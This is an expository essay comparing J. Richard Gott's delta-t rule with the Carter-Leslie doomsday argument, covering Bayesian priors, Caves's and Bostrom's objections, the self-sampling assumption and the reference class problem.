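# Gott's delta-t argument and the Carter-Leslie doomsday argument compared

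## The two arguments as first stated, 1969 to 1993

The doomsday argument is an attempt to estimate how long humanity will last, based on our place in its history. If humanity had an immense future, everyone alive today would be among a tiny, early fraction of all the humans who will ever live. Supporters of the argument think that position would be odd enough to count as evidence that humanity's future is shorter than most people suppose.

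The doomsday argument has two versions. The delta-t argument, from the Princeton astrophysicist J. Richard Gott III, starts from how long the species has existed. The Carter-Leslie argument, named after the physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie, starts from birth rank, a person's position in the order of all human births. The two look so alike that some writers treat them as one argument. Whether one can be sound without the other is still disputed.

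A few terms from probability theory are needed to follow the two arguments. The prior is the probability someone gives a hypothesis before taking a piece of evidence into account, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior odds between two rival hypotheses equal the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the likelihoods.

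Carter (1983), in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, illustrated this with wheat disappearing from a barn. Suppose mice and rats are equally plausible culprits, and the first animal trapped is a mouse. If the only trap available was a mousetrap, which would hardly ever catch a rat, the catch is little evidence against rats. A mouse was likely on either theory, so the likelihoods are about equal and the odds stay about the same. Carter's anthropic principle applies the same reasoning to human observers. We can observe only from places and times where observers exist, and the likelihoods have to allow for that. Much of the doomsday dispute is about how to make this allowance when the evidence is our own date or birth rank.

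### Gott at the Berlin Wall

Gott (1997), in *A grim reckoning*, traced the idea to a summer holiday in 1969, after he had graduated from Harvard. He visited the Berlin Wall, then eight years old, and wondered how long it would last. He had no special knowledge of East-West relations, but he had not come to watch the Wall go up or come down, so nothing tied his visit to a particular point in its history. He reasoned that there was therefore a 50% chance that he was seeing it in the middle half of its existence. At the start of that half, a quarter of the Wall's life is over and three quarters remain, so its future is three times as long as its past. At the end, its future is a third as long as its past. Gott told a friend that the Wall had a 50% chance of lasting more than another two and two-thirds years but less than another 24. It came down 20 years later, in November 1989.

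He published the general rule in *Nature* on 27 May 1993, raising the level of confidence to the 95% that scientists more commonly use. To derive it, write r for the fraction of a thing's lifetime that is already over when someone looks at it. If the moment is random, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The remaining time divided by the age is (1 − r)/r. Now cut 2.5%, or one fortieth, off each end of the lifetime. At r = 1/40 the ratio is 39, and at r = 39/40 it is 1/39. So, with 95% probability:

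age/39 < remaining time < 39 × age

Other confidence levels work the same way. The remaining time exceeds Y times the age exactly when r is smaller than 1/(1 + Y), which has probability 1/(1 + Y). The chance that the remaining time exceeds the age is therefore one half, and the chance that it exceeds nine times the age is one tenth.

Gott justifies treating the moment as random by the Copernican principle, the assumption that our position is not special unless we have evidence that it is. Astronomers apply this principle to places. When Edwin Hubble saw galaxies receding in roughly equal numbers in every direction, they concluded that the view must look like that from every galaxy, not that ours is at the centre. Gott applies the principle to time as well. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years. If the present is an unremarkable moment in that history, the species has, with 95%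 probability, between 5,100 and 7.8 million years left. Gott notes that the implied total, 205,000 to 8 million years, fits the record of comparable species: *Homo erectus* lasted 1.6 million years, the Neanderthals 300,000, and the average mammal species 2 million. This is weak support, though, because an interval that wide would include most lifetimes anyone might have guessed.

Gott allows exceptions. A wedding guest cannot use the rule to predict how long the marriage will last, because the guest is there to see it begin. The rule also doesn't work for the universe, since intelligent observers appeared only long after the Big Bang and see only part of its timeline. Where records of similar cases exist, as they do for human lifespans, Gott agrees that they give better predictions. He reserves the formula for things like the human race, of which we know only one. He gives these examples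 but no general test for when a moment counts as random. In *The Doomsday Argument*, the sixth chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) regretted that Gott had said no more about this.

Gott checked the rule against events. On the day his paper appeared in May 1993, he listed the 44 plays and musicals then open on and off Broadway. According to Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, 40 had since closed, all within the limits. *Kiss of the Spider Woman*, which had been open for 24 days, ran for another 765. The rule was also right about 295 of the 313 national leaders in office on that date and wrong about 17, with one case still undecided. These results confirm that a date chosen without regard to the things observed falls very near their beginning or end about as rarely as the rule predicts. They don't show whether 95% is the right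 figure for a single thing when we know more about it than its age.

### Birth rank and the urns

The Carter-Leslie argument starts with two urns. In an example that Gott adapted from Leslie, one urn holds balls numbered 1 to 10 and the other holds balls numbered 1 to 1,000. Someone picks an urn at random, draws a ball, and finds that it is number 7. The probability of drawing that number is 1/10 from the first urn and 1/1,000 from the second, so the odds are now 100 to 1 that the ball came from the first.

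In the urn analogy, the balls are people, the unknown number of balls is the total number of humans who will ever live, and the number on the ball drawn is a person's birth rank. Kopf, Krtouš and Page (1994) stated the assumption precisely in *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?*: in a history containing N people, an observer is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to N. Each of those ranks therefore has a likelihood of 1/N, and any higher rank has a likelihood of zero. The posterior for each total still possible is then proportional to its prior divided by N, which shifts probability from larger totals to smaller ones.

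Bostrom works the sum with two hypotheses. Either there will have been 200 billion humans in total or there will have been 200 trillion. Suppose that, going by the known dangers and leaving birth rank aside, someone gives the smaller total a prior of 5% and the larger one 95%. People alive at the start of the 21st century have a birth rank of about 60 billion. The likelihood of that rank is 1 in 200 billion on the smaller total and 1 in 200 trillion on the larger, a ratio of 1,000 to 1. The posterior for the smaller total is therefore

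(0.05 × 1,000) / (0.05 × 1,000 + 0.95 × 1) = 50 / 50.95

or about 98%.

Any rank up to 200 billion would give the same answer as 60 billion, because both totals leave room for it. The prior matters much more. Someone who began 99.99% sure of the larger total would still be about 91% sure of it afterwards. Leslie insisted that the argument raises the probability of an early end by some factor, so the result depends on how likely an early end seemed beforehand. In *The end is nigh*, Leslie (1996) reviewed nuclear war, biological weapons, pollution and stranger hazards, and put the risk of extinction within five centuries at about 5%. The doomsday argument led him to raise that to 40%. This is roughly a thirteenfold rise in the odds, far less than the factor of 1,000 in Bostrom's illustration.

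The doomsday argument depends on the comparison with the urn. *Do Doomsday's Proponents Think We Were Born Yesterday?* (2002), a reply to Leslie in the journal *Philosophy*, rejects what it identifies as the essential presupposition, that drawing a name from an urn is "sufficiently similar to the case of being born into the world". No random draw assigned us our places in the birth order. Kopf and colleagues raise the more practical worry that anyone reading their paper knows English, and so could hardly have been the first human. They accept Leslie's answer, which is to identify the observer only by characteristics unrelated to birth order, and they suspect that anthropic reasoning would be impossible without some such rule. Bostrom later stated the principle behind the urn comparison precisely and named it the self-sampling assumption.

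### What Carter said and what Leslie published

Bostrom writes that Carter had the argument first but did not publish it, and that Leslie was the first to set it out clearly in print, in 1989. In *Doomsday Revisited*, Carter (2022) also says that he left the argument unpublished after presenting it some forty years earlier at a Cambridge meeting organised by the astronomer Martin Rees.

Carter explains that in the lecture he had assumed that population grows exponentially, doubling about once every 35 years. On that model, the number of people who have ever lived is only about the number alive now. If the future holds roughly as many lives as the past, growth would have to stop abruptly within a few generations. He then learned from United Nations estimates that the doubling time had halved with each successive doubling, while the number of people living through each one stayed near ten billion.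 With about ten doublings since our species emerged, some hundred billion people have lived, and the same reasoning leaves room for about a hundred billion more. Carter found this less alarming, but he still thinks that it rules out both perpetual growth and a large population sustained for ever.

In his 1983 paper, Carter sets up the Bayesian method and applies it to how common life is on other planets, whether gravity weakens with time, and how long intelligent life takes to evolve. Human extinction comes up only in the discussion printed at the end, where Carter at most hints at the doomsday argument. The astronomer W. H. McCrea asked about the part that catastrophe seemed to play in Carter's scheme. Carter replied that the word would better suit a man-made ecological disaster, which "might well be discussed with reference to the anthropic principle" but had nothing directly to do with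 his talk.

McCutcheon (2018), in *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?*, nevertheless finds the basis for a subtler argument in that paper. Carter's examples all compare general theories, not single events. McCutcheon therefore uses birth rank as evidence about theories of what share of human-like species dies out early, and then works out what follows for our species. If the possible totals are again 200 billion and 200 trillion, but this time equally likely, the urn calculation raises the probability of the smaller total from 50% to 99.9%. McCutcheon's method raises it to about 86% if every possible share was equally credible beforehand, and to only 66% if middling shares were more credible. For someone already certain that exactly half of all such species die out early, learning their birth rank would leave the probability at 50%.

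McCutcheon's account hardly conflicts with Bostrom's history of who published what. McCutcheon remarks in a footnote that Carter "didn't publish on Doomsday per se", and reconstructs the argument from what Carter's principles imply, by analogy with the paper's other cases.

At first Leslie knew Carter's argument only through rumours passed on by the physicist Frank Tipler. Leslie published his first papers on it in 1989, one of them in the bulletin of the Canadian Nuclear Society, and more than a dozen followed. He supplied much of what philosophers now discuss, including the analogies, the insistence on a prior based on real dangers, and replies to many objections. He also argued that people who take the risk more seriously may do more to reduce it. Tipler seems to have coined the name "doomsday argument", according to Kopf and colleagues, who learned this from Leslie and add that Carter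 objected to the word "doom". The physicist H. B. Nielsen also published a variant in 1989, and Gott arrived at his own independently.

### Moments, people and the galaxy

Carter states most clearly what he takes to be random in *Anthropic Principle in Cosmology* (Carter 2004), a lecture given in Paris. A cosmologist who thinks our surroundings are typical of the whole universe is in effect spreading the prior probability of our situation evenly over space and time. Carter would spread it evenly over observers comparable to ourselves, so empty regions get none and a crowded century gets more than a sparse one. Within our own civilisation, every person counts equally, whether past, present or future, which makes it unlikely that we come exceptionally early. The physicist Freeman Dyson had rejected this conclusion in 1996. According to Carter, Dyson gives prior probability only to the position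 he actually occupies, so applying Bayes' theorem changes nothing. Carter objects that this artificially separates oneself from other people who are plainly comparable.

Carter credits the thesis mainly to Leslie and says that Gott reached it "from a slightly different point of view", but the numerical difference is large. Gott's rule, as he applies it to the age of the species, gives every moment the same weight. An 80-year lifetime is 1/2,500 of our species' 200,000 years, yet Leslie estimates that about one in ten of all the humans who have ever lived are alive now. Someone who is a random person, rather than an observer at a random moment, should therefore expect to live late in that history.

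Bostrom therefore applies Gott's rule to a "population clock", which advances by one unit with each birth. With 60 billion births so far, the 95% confidence interval for future births is 1.5 billion to 2.3 trillion. If the population levelled off at 12 billion and people lived to 80, there would be a 75% chance of humanity going extinct within 1,200 years. When the rule is applied to the age of the species instead, it gives a 75% chance of extinction within 600,000 years.

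Gott's argument differs from Leslie's even when both count births instead of years. Gott's rule gives everyone the same interval, whereas Leslie's reasoning adjusts the probability each person starts with, so two people who start far apart may also finish far apart. When Gott's rule is applied to births, the chance of a total of 200 trillion or more is 0.03%, whatever anyone believed beforehand, while Bostrom's imagined reasoner, who began at 95%, ends at about 2%. Gott's 1993 paper mentions no prior, though he explained a year later that he had been relying on a vague one, proportional to 1/T for a total duration T. Carter's reasoning also overlaps with Gott's, because when Carter expects about as many future lives as past ones, he is giving the midpoint of Gott's rule, counted in births.

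Gott also reasoned from birth rank for some questions. He argued that colonising the whole galaxy would multiply the human population by about a billion. Everyone alive today would then have been among the first billionth of all humans to be born, so he put the chance of such colonisation at about one in a billion. He noted that Carter, Leslie and Nielsen had reached similar conclusions. He applied the same reasoning to readers who expect some new technology to guarantee our future, asking why, if intelligent machines or genetically engineered people are going to flourish for a billion years, those readers are not among them.

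This calculation uses the same people and proportions as the Carter-Leslie argument, but it reaches its answer as Gott does, without using prior odds. One in a billion is the likelihood of so early a birth rank if we do colonise the galaxy. Leslie would multiply the prior odds of colonisation by that likelihood. Someone who began at even odds would end at about the same figure, one in a billion, but someone who had thought colonisation a million times likelier than not would end at about one in a thousand.

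## The dispute over Gott's missing prior, 1994 to 2008

Gott's 1993 paper moves from a fact about random moments to a prediction about a particular thing whose age we know. That step requires a prior, which Gott did not give. In 1994 *Nature* printed several critical letters and Gott's reply.

One letter, by S. Goodman, attacked the principle of indifference, the idea that people who know nothing about a quantity should treat all its possible values as equally probable. *An Empirical Critique of Two Versions of the Doomsday Argument*, by the philosopher Elliott Sober (2003), recounts the objection. Someone who has no idea how many years a thing will last also has no idea about the square or the square root of that number, and indifference about each gives a different answer. If a wall will last at most 100 years, and every number of years is equally probable, it has a 50% chance of lasting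 less than 50 years. But the square root of its lifetime lies between 0 and 10, and if every value of the square root is equally probable, there is a 50% chance that it is below 5, which means the wall lasts less than 25 years.

Gott replied that some uses of indifference are sound and that the Copernican principle is one of them. His reply leaves open which quantity to be indifferent about. Sober points out that spreading probability evenly over years, as Gott does, is incompatible with spreading it evenly over people, as Leslie does, unless births are spread evenly over human history.

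P. Buch's letter did more to shape the later debate. The physicist Carlton Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, credits Buch with showing that, without a prior, probability theory gives no basis for going from the assumption that we observe something at a random moment to a prediction of how long it will last. Buch also found that a prior proportional to 1/T, where T is the total duration, would produce Gott's rule, but thought that prior unreasonable. Gott accepted the Bayesian calculation and defended the prior.

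### Gott's rule as a Bayesian calculation

Write t for the age of a thing and T for its total lifetime. The prior is proportional to 1/T. If the moment of observation is random, the likelihood of finding the age to be t is also proportional to 1/T, for every lifetime of at least t. It is zero for shorter lifetimes, since a thing cannot be older than it will ever get. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives a posterior proportional to 1/T². The area under the curve 1/T² is 1/t beyond t and 1/(kt) beyond kt, so dividing the second area by the first gives

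P(T > kt) = 1/k

The total therefore has a 1/40 chance of being more than 40 times the age and a 1/40 chance of being less than 40/39 times the age. Gott's 95% interval is the range between these two limits.

This version of the rule also stays consistent as time passes. A process that has lasted 10 minutes has a 1/40 chance of lasting more than 400 minutes in total and a 50% chance of stopping before 20 minutes. If it is still going at 20 minutes, the probability of each longer lifetime doubles, so the 1/40 becomes 1/20. The rule gives the same figure when applied directly to a process that has lasted 20 minutes. Monton and Roush (2001), in *Gott's Doomsday Argument*, had argued that certain versions of Gott's reasoning are incompatible with Bayesian updating, but the version with an explicit prior passes this consistency test.

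The calculation works for counts as well as for times. Gott illustrates this with a problem published in 1939 by Harold Jeffreys, after whom the 1/T prior is often named. A traveller in an unfamiliar town sees a tram numbered 100. If the town numbers its trams from 1 upwards, how many does it have? Jeffreys used a prior proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of trams, and a likelihood of 1/n for each n of at least 100. This gives a 50% chance of 200 trams or more, and a 10% chance of 1,000 or more.

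Birth rank takes the place of the tram's number in the Carter-Leslie argument. If r is the rank and N is the total number of births, the likelihood of the rank is 1/N, as in the urn calculation. With a prior proportional to 1/N, the posterior is r/N², and the chance that the total exceeds k times the rank is again 1/k. Benétreau-Dupin (2018) gives this derivation in *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* and traces the variant to Gott's 1994 reply. Setting k to 20 gives a 95% chance that the total is at most 20 times the rank, or 1.2 trillion births for a rank of 60 billion.

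With this 1/N prior, the Carter-Leslie calculation is Gott's rule applied to a count of births. Gott had applied it that way himself. *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (Olum, 2000) reports that Gott took 70 billion past births and inferred between 1.8 billion and 2.7 trillion future ones. With another prior, the two methods give different results. If the prior falls off as 1/N² instead, the 95% limit from the Carter-Leslie calculation drops from 20 times the birth rank to about 4.5 times.

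### Why the arguments seem to point in opposite directions

The philosophers Bradley Monton and Brian Kierland (2006), in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, stress a contrast that seems hard to reconcile with this equivalence. The Carter-Leslie argument always makes an earlier end more probable. Gott's rule predicts a longer future for an older thing than for a younger one, and it can make a pessimist more hopeful. Someone who thought humanity had almost no chance of reaching an age of a million years would have to raise that chance to one in five on adopting Gott's rule.

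The pessimist becomes more hopeful by replacing one prior with another, not by learning our position in history. The rest of the puzzle comes from confusing two comparisons. Carter and Leslie compare a person's beliefs before and after treating a birth rank as a random draw. In his claim about older and younger things, Gott compares the predictions for two different ages, both made after the update.

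To see both, suppose that the total number of births, N, must lie between 60 billion and 60 trillion, with a prior proportional to 1/N in that range. The prior probability of a total above 1.2 trillion is then about 57%. This prior already accounts for the 60 billion births so far, because it excludes every smaller total. If a person also treats their birth rank of 60 billion as a random draw from all births, the probability falls to about 5%. The table adds a second person with the same prior but a rank of 600 billion.

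| Birth rank | Chance of more than 1.2 trillion births, given only that the total is at least this rank | The same chance once the rank counts as a random draw | Median number of births still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 billion | 57% | 5% | 60 billion |
| 600 billion | 85% | 49% | 590 billion |

In each row, the chance of a large total falls, as Carter and Leslie maintain. But the person with the higher rank expects more future births, as Gott's rule implies, because a higher rank rules out more of the small totals. Treating any given rank as a random draw then favours the smaller of the remaining totals.

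The shift towards smaller totals is the more secure of the two patterns, because if a rank has a likelihood of 1/N, the shift follows from any prior that leaves more than one total possible. Whether an older thing has a longer future depends on the prior. Older adults, for example, can expect fewer remaining years than younger ones. On extinction, Sober cites the biologist Leigh Van Valen, who in 1973 gathered evidence that the risk for a genus or family does not depend on how long it has existed. If this were true of species too, we could not use our 200,000 years so far to predict how long we have left.

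### The case for the scale-invariant prior

Gott called the 1/T prior "the appropriate vague Bayesian prior" and argued that every intelligent observer could use it. He reasoned that if they all did, a poll of their results would have to agree with the Copernican principle, as it does with this prior. Monton and Kierland object that this reasoning is circular for anyone who wants a reason to accept Gott's argument. They find a better defence of the prior in a 1968 paper by the physicist E. T. Jaynes.

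Jaynes considered someone who knows so little about a duration that changing the unit of measurement would make no difference. Measured in months, a lifetime is a number 12 times as large as in years, but the person's knowledge is the same, so the prior should have the same form. Writing w(T) for the prior density, this requires

w(αT) = w(T)/α

for every positive factor α, and only a prior proportional to 1/T satisfies it. It is therefore called the scale-invariant prior. It gives equal probability to any two ranges whose ends stand in the same ratio, so a lifetime of 1 to 10 years is as probable as one of 10 to 100 years, or of 1,000 to 10,000.

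The scale-invariant prior also avoids part of Goodman's objection. If the prior for a lifetime T is proportional to 1/T, the priors for T² and √T have the same form, so they don't conflict. The objection still applies to the likelihood, because we must choose whether to treat our position as uniformly distributed over years, births or something else.

Jaynes's argument works only for someone who has no idea of the scale, which is rare. Monton and Kierland point out that the Sun's finite lifetime limits how long processes on Earth can last. They call Jaynes's result beautiful but "not typically applicable in practice". Caves adds that governments and journals depend on people, whose loyalties and management change over a generation of about 30 years. Gott answers that he uses the prior because he doesn't know the scale, not because he thinks there isn't one. This reply is fair for intelligent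 species, since we know of only one, but less convincing for the Berlin Wall, because a visitor in 1969 knew a good deal about how long governments and their borders tend to last.

The scale-invariant prior also has a technical problem. It gives the same weight to every tenfold range of durations, and there are infinitely many such ranges, so the weights add up to infinity instead of one. Buch counted this against Gott's rule. Gott replied that the posterior does sum to one, which is what matters for a prediction, and Caves agrees with him on this point. Some statisticians and philosophers still reject priors that don't sum to one.

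Gott also suggested cutting the prior off at some tiny and some enormous lifetime, with an upper limit of 10^5,000,000 years. Olum applies this prior to the Berlin Wall on the day it was built. The range from 1 to 100,000 years covers five factors of ten out of roughly five million, so the Wall would have had about one chance in a million of lasting for a time in that range, which nobody believed in 1961. The prior gives sensible predictions in 1969 only because the likelihood multiplies it by another 1/T. If the Wall's age only ruled out lifetimes under eight years, the same prior would make it almost certain that the Wall would outlast the Sun.

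### Caves on known and unknown ages

Caves's main objection is that Gott's rule can be right about a group of observers but wrong for one who has learned a thing's age. He made it in 2000 and restated it with diagrams in 2008, in a paper with the same main title, *Predicting future duration from present age*. His most extreme example is a timer that always runs for 30 minutes and then releases poison gas. If many prisoners look at such timers at random moments while they are running, half of them look during the first 15 minutes, when more time remains than has passed, so Gott's rule is right about the group. But suppose one prisoner sees that 20 minutes have passed. The rule gives this prisoner a 50% chance of at least 20 more minutes, while anyone who knows how the timer works knows that exactly 10 remain.

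Gott's 95% is an average over observations made at every age, so it is correct for any prior if the observations are spread evenly over the lifetimes. But someone who knows the age is asking only about things that have reached that age, and for them the prior matters. Caves rules out every lifetime shorter than the age and scales up the remaining probabilities until they sum to one. He drops the extra factor of 1/T because a longer process is also more likely to be under way when someone looks, which cancels it. On his analysis, Gott's predictions therefore require a prior of 1/T² instead of 1/T.

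One of Gott's own examples, the journal *Nature*, shows how much the prior matters. *Nature* was 123 years old in 1993, and Gott's rule gives it a 50% chance of lasting more than another 123 years. Caves calculates that the chance is about 13% if an established journal faces a constant risk of closure and has an average of 60 years left. If the risk declines as the journal ages, but more slowly than Gott's rule implies, the chance is about 30%. Caves wants to show that a forecast for a journal of known age has to come from some such model, whether or not the forecaster states it. He does not claim that either of these two models is right.

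The objection succeeds against Gott's original claim that a random moment is enough for a prediction. The prediction still follows for someone who accepts the scale-invariant prior and the 1/T likelihood, because together they make the chance of exceeding k times the age 1/k at every age, but that person has to defend both assumptions.

Caves tried to settle the matter with a bet. In December 1999 he had a notary certify a list of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department. Gott's rule gives each dog a 50% chance of living to twice its age. For each of the six dogs over 10 years old, Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 that the dog would die before reaching twice its age, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour. By the rule, Gott could expect to gain $3,000. He declined, saying "I don't do bets". By June 2008 all six dogs had died without reaching twice their age.

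Gott objected that the oldest dogs in a sample are "special by definition", and that his formula applies to a random dog or to all 24 together. He expected the 95% interval to be right for at least 22 of the 24. Caves took this as a concession, since Gott kept making predictions for individual things whose ages he knew. But we know a 10-year-old dog is old only because we know how long other dogs live. We have no such data on other intelligent species, so we can't tell whether ours, at 200,000 years, is old or young.

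### Cases without other data

Gott's defence of the rule depends on this lack of comparable cases. In his 1994 reply, he agreed that the rule does not apply to radioactive decay at a known rate. Caves gives the example of an excited atom that decays after 20 minutes on average. Under Gott's rule, an atom that has lasted 15 minutes has a one in five chance of lasting another hour. The true chance is about one in twenty, whatever the atom's age. Gott kept the rule for cases where the rate is unknown. The scale-invariant prior for that rate leads back to a prior of 1/T for the lifetime.

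Caves accused Gott of offering a universal rule that excludes all other information. Monton and Kierland call this reading uncharitable and cite the restrictions Gott placed on the rule. But Gott was not consistent. He told readers of *New Scientist* that they could predict roughly how long something will last "without knowing anything other than its current age", and he applied the formula to Christianity, General Motors and himself.

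When Gott had other data, he used them to narrow the estimate. Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days when the 1993 paper appeared. The rule gave him between 3 and 4,953 more days in office. Using the record of earlier presidents narrowed the range to 72 to 4,295 days, and adding the constitutional limits on a president's term narrowed it to 226 to 2,796. Clinton left office 2,795 days later, within all three ranges. Gott compares the rule to a telescope that correctly places a source within a large patch of sky before a better telescope places it within a smaller one.

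It is harder to say whether humanity counts as a case without other data. In *The Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom imagines someone who knows of a plot to blow up Stonehenge that night, and he thinks that we plainly have relevant information about our own future too. Gott himself used the record of mammals to estimate that a random mammal species will last between 50,000 and 7.4 million more years. The upper limit is close to the one from his rule, but the lower limit is about ten times as high as the rule's, so the choice of data matters most for the risk of an early end.

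Gott also considered someone who starts from a prior based on the characteristics of the human race. Multiplying that prior by the likelihood of living only 200,000 years after our species began would make the person more pessimistic, he wrote, "as argued by Leslie and Carter". Gott preferred the scale-invariant prior because people's own priors differ and, in his view, would rest on speculation alone, whereas Leslie started from the known dangers.

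## Bostrom's Anthropic Bias (2002) and the choice of reference class

The argument over priors does not address the likelihood, 1/T or 1/N, which Gott and Leslie both need and get by treating us as a random draw. Much of Bostrom's *Anthropic Bias* is about when we may do so. In *The Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom calls Gott's version incorrect and Leslie's a great improvement that still has gaps. He tries to fill some of them to give the argument its best chance, but thinks it still fails.

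He also thinks that most critics reject it for bad reasons. In the next chapter, *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, he says that he has probably met more than a hundred objections. One is that a Cro-Magnon could have used the argument and would have been badly wrong. Bostrom agrees, but replies that a method can mislead a few people and still give most people the right answer. If all humans guess that they are not among the first tenth of humans ever to live, 90% of them will be right.

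### The self-sampling assumption

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), one should reason as if one were randomly drawn from a set of observers, called one's reference class. Bostrom's assumption does not require that a physical process selected us. Suppose a dungeon has 100 cells, 90 blue on the outside and ten red, with one prisoner in each. A prisoner who knows only this should be 90% confident of being in a blue cell, even if everyone has been there since birth and no lottery took place.

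The number of prisoners is fixed, but in the doomsday argument the number of observers is in question. For that case Bostrom uses a thought experiment called Incubator, set out in *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*. A machine tosses a fair coin in an otherwise empty world. If the coin lands tails, the machine creates one room containing a man with a black beard. If it lands heads, the machine creates that room and a second one, whose occupant has a white beard. The rooms are dark, and everyone knows the set-up.

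In the dark, a man should give tails a probability of 1/2. Then the lights come on and he sees that his beard is black. This was certain on tails, but by SSA it had a probability of only 1/2 on heads. Bayes' theorem gives

P(tails | black beard) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 2/3

One might think that a black beard is no evidence at all, since the machine creates a black-bearded man either way. But a white beard would have proved that the coin landed heads. If one possible finding would raise the probability of heads, the other has to lower it. (Bostrom rejects the self-indication assumption, which would favour heads from the start because more observers then exist.)

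In the doomsday argument, we are in the position of the black-bearded man, because early humans exist however long humanity lasts. Later humans, like the white-bearded man, exist under only one of the hypotheses.

### From years to births

SSA distributes probability over observers rather than dates, so it gives more probability to populous centuries, as Carter's reasoning does. Gott agreed on this point, writing in 1997 that we are likely to live in a populous century because most people are born in one. In the abstract of his *Nature* paper, *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993), he derived his limits for the species from the assumption that "you are a random intelligent observer". But a random observer lives at a random date only if the number of observers stays constant.

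This is why Bostrom's population clock counts births instead of years. To convert its interval of 1.5 billion to 2.3 trillion future births into dates, we need to know the future birth rate. A population of 12 billion who live to 80 has 150 million births a year, and at that rate the interval is about 10 to 15,600 years. With a population a hundredth of that size, it is about 1,000 to 1.6 million years. The effect would be the same if the population stayed at 12 billion but people lived a hundred times as long.

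Even a sound doomsday argument would not necessarily imply early extinction. According to Bostrom, the population might instead shrink, or our descendants might change so much that they no longer belong in our reference class.

### Bostrom's objections to Gott

Counting births instead of years doesn't supply the prior that Gott's argument lacks. Bostrom uses the example of a plot to destroy Stonehenge to argue against Gott's rule. If the rule applies whatever else we know, even the conspirators should expect the monument to last for a long time, which is absurd. If it applies only when we have no other relevant information, it doesn't apply to humanity, because we do have such information.

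This is a good reason not to take Gott's 95% as a final answer, but it is less clear that our knowledge makes the species' age or our birth rank irrelevant. Knowing about nuclear weapons and asteroids is not much like knowing that a bomb will go off tonight, and it gives no definite probability of extinction. But someone who combined even a vague estimate of these dangers with a likelihood of 1/N would be using Leslie's method, not Gott's.

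Bostrom's other objection rests on his no-outsider requirement, which is that the sample could not have fallen outside the population or period whose size we are estimating. Suppose someone will build a wall at an unknown date in a period of 1,000 years, and the wall is equally likely to last 10 years or 100. A traveller who arrives at a random time in the period is ten times as likely to find the wall standing if it lasts 100 years. If the traveller finds it standing in its fifth year, the age favours the shorter life, because a standing wall is ten times as likely to be in its fifth year if it lasts only 10 years. The two factors cancel, so the two lifetimes are still equally likely. Gott's rule includes only the factor that favours the shorter life. Caves later reached both of Bostrom's objections independently.

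The same cancellation can undo the Carter-Leslie argument. Suppose we knew that the universe contained a million small civilisations, with 200 billion people each, and a million large ones, with 200 trillion each. We don't know which kind ours is, but the known dangers suggest a 5% chance that it is small. Bostrom then takes account of two facts in turn:

- We are human. A random observer is 1,000 times as likely to belong to a given civilisation if it is large, so the chance that ours is small falls from 5% to about 0.005%.
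- We are among the first 200 billion members of our species. This is certain in a small civilisation and has a probability of 1 in 1,000 in a large one, so the chance that ours is small goes back up to 5%.

Someone who left out the other civilisations would have arrived at 98%. Their mistake would be to treat themselves as a random human when they are a random member of a larger group whose make-up they know. Bostrom similarly argues that, since we know how long other people live, a baby should not expect to die within days just because it would otherwise be very early in its life.

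Merely suspecting that aliens exist would not have this effect. Bostrom says that if we don't know what share of civilisations is small, our early position would be evidence that the share is larger than we thought, and the doomsday argument would still have force. Leslie rejected the no-outsider requirement altogether.

The requirement weakens Gott's everyday examples more than his forecast for humanity. A tourist could easily have visited Berlin before the Wall went up or after it came down, but no human could have observed the human species from outside its lifespan. If we know of no other observers, there may be none outside that period to account for.

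### The gap in Leslie's version

Leslie does use a prior, but Bostrom thinks he has not fully justified the likelihood. Bostrom imagines a Mr Simpson, who draws ball number 7 from an urn that holds either ten balls or a million, and who insists that the odds are still even. But if, before looking at the ball he had drawn, Simpson would have given number 7 a chance of one in ten with ten balls in the urn and one in a million with a million, he has to change his odds after seeing it.

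We can't put the same question to someone who doubts the doomsday argument, because there was no moment when they had drawn their birth rank but not yet looked at it. Leslie instead needs a hypothetical situation in which the doubter knows everything relevant about the dangers to humanity, doesn't know their own birth rank, and agrees that every rank is equally likely.

Bostrom tries to construct a case in which we start out ignorant of our birth rank and then learn it. Suppose scientists find evidence that our species is one of a million similar ones spread through space and time. We would then have no idea of our rank among all observers. If later evidence showed that we were alone after all, we would learn that our rank was about 60 billion, and the doomsday calculation could begin. But this doesn't work, because even while we believed in the other species, we would know that we came about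 60 billionth in our own. A doubter could therefore refuse to treat all positions within the species as equally likely.

Bostrom doesn't present this as a refutation. People who find the urn comparison convincing can go on using it, but he knows of no argument that compels anyone else to accept it. Gott's everyday examples don't have this problem, since a visitor could arrive at the Berlin Wall without knowing its age and then read the date on a sign.

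### Who belongs in the reference class

Leslie thought the choice of reference class might not matter much. We could count descendants with three arms or "godlike intelligence" as human, or count only people like ourselves. Each choice would answer a different question, just as someone drawing coloured balls from an urn can ask about the red ones or only about the dark red ones. If a narrow class made the end look absurdly close, a suitably low prior would correct for it.

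Bostrom tests this with a person who has haemophilia and wants to know how many haemophiliacs there will ever be. Using one's rank among haemophiliacs seems reasonable as long as they remain a steady share of the population. But if gene therapy might permanently eliminate the condition, a haemophiliac who used this class would have to become more confident that the therapy will succeed, because success would make their own position less unusually early. Having haemophilia hardly seems to be evidence about whether a treatment will succeed.

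In another example, two reference classes give different answers. Suppose you are sure that people who know that Crick and Watson discovered the structure of DNA will die out exactly when humanity does, and you think there is a 25% chance that this will happen before 2100. You belong to both groups, so Leslie's rule would let you use either as your reference class. As an illustration, say there will be 75 billion humans in total if the end is early and 750 billion if it is late. Your rank among humans then favours an early end by 10 to 1, which raises the 25% to 77%. If the corresponding totals for people who know about the discovery are 5 billion and 500 billion, your rank among them favours an early end by 100 to 1, which raises the 25% to 97%.

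Both answers concern the same event and start from the same prior. Lowering the prior would not reconcile them, and the prior should express what you believe about the dangers rather than be adjusted to repair the result. This is the reference class problem. SSA gives different answers for different reference classes and does not determine which class to use.

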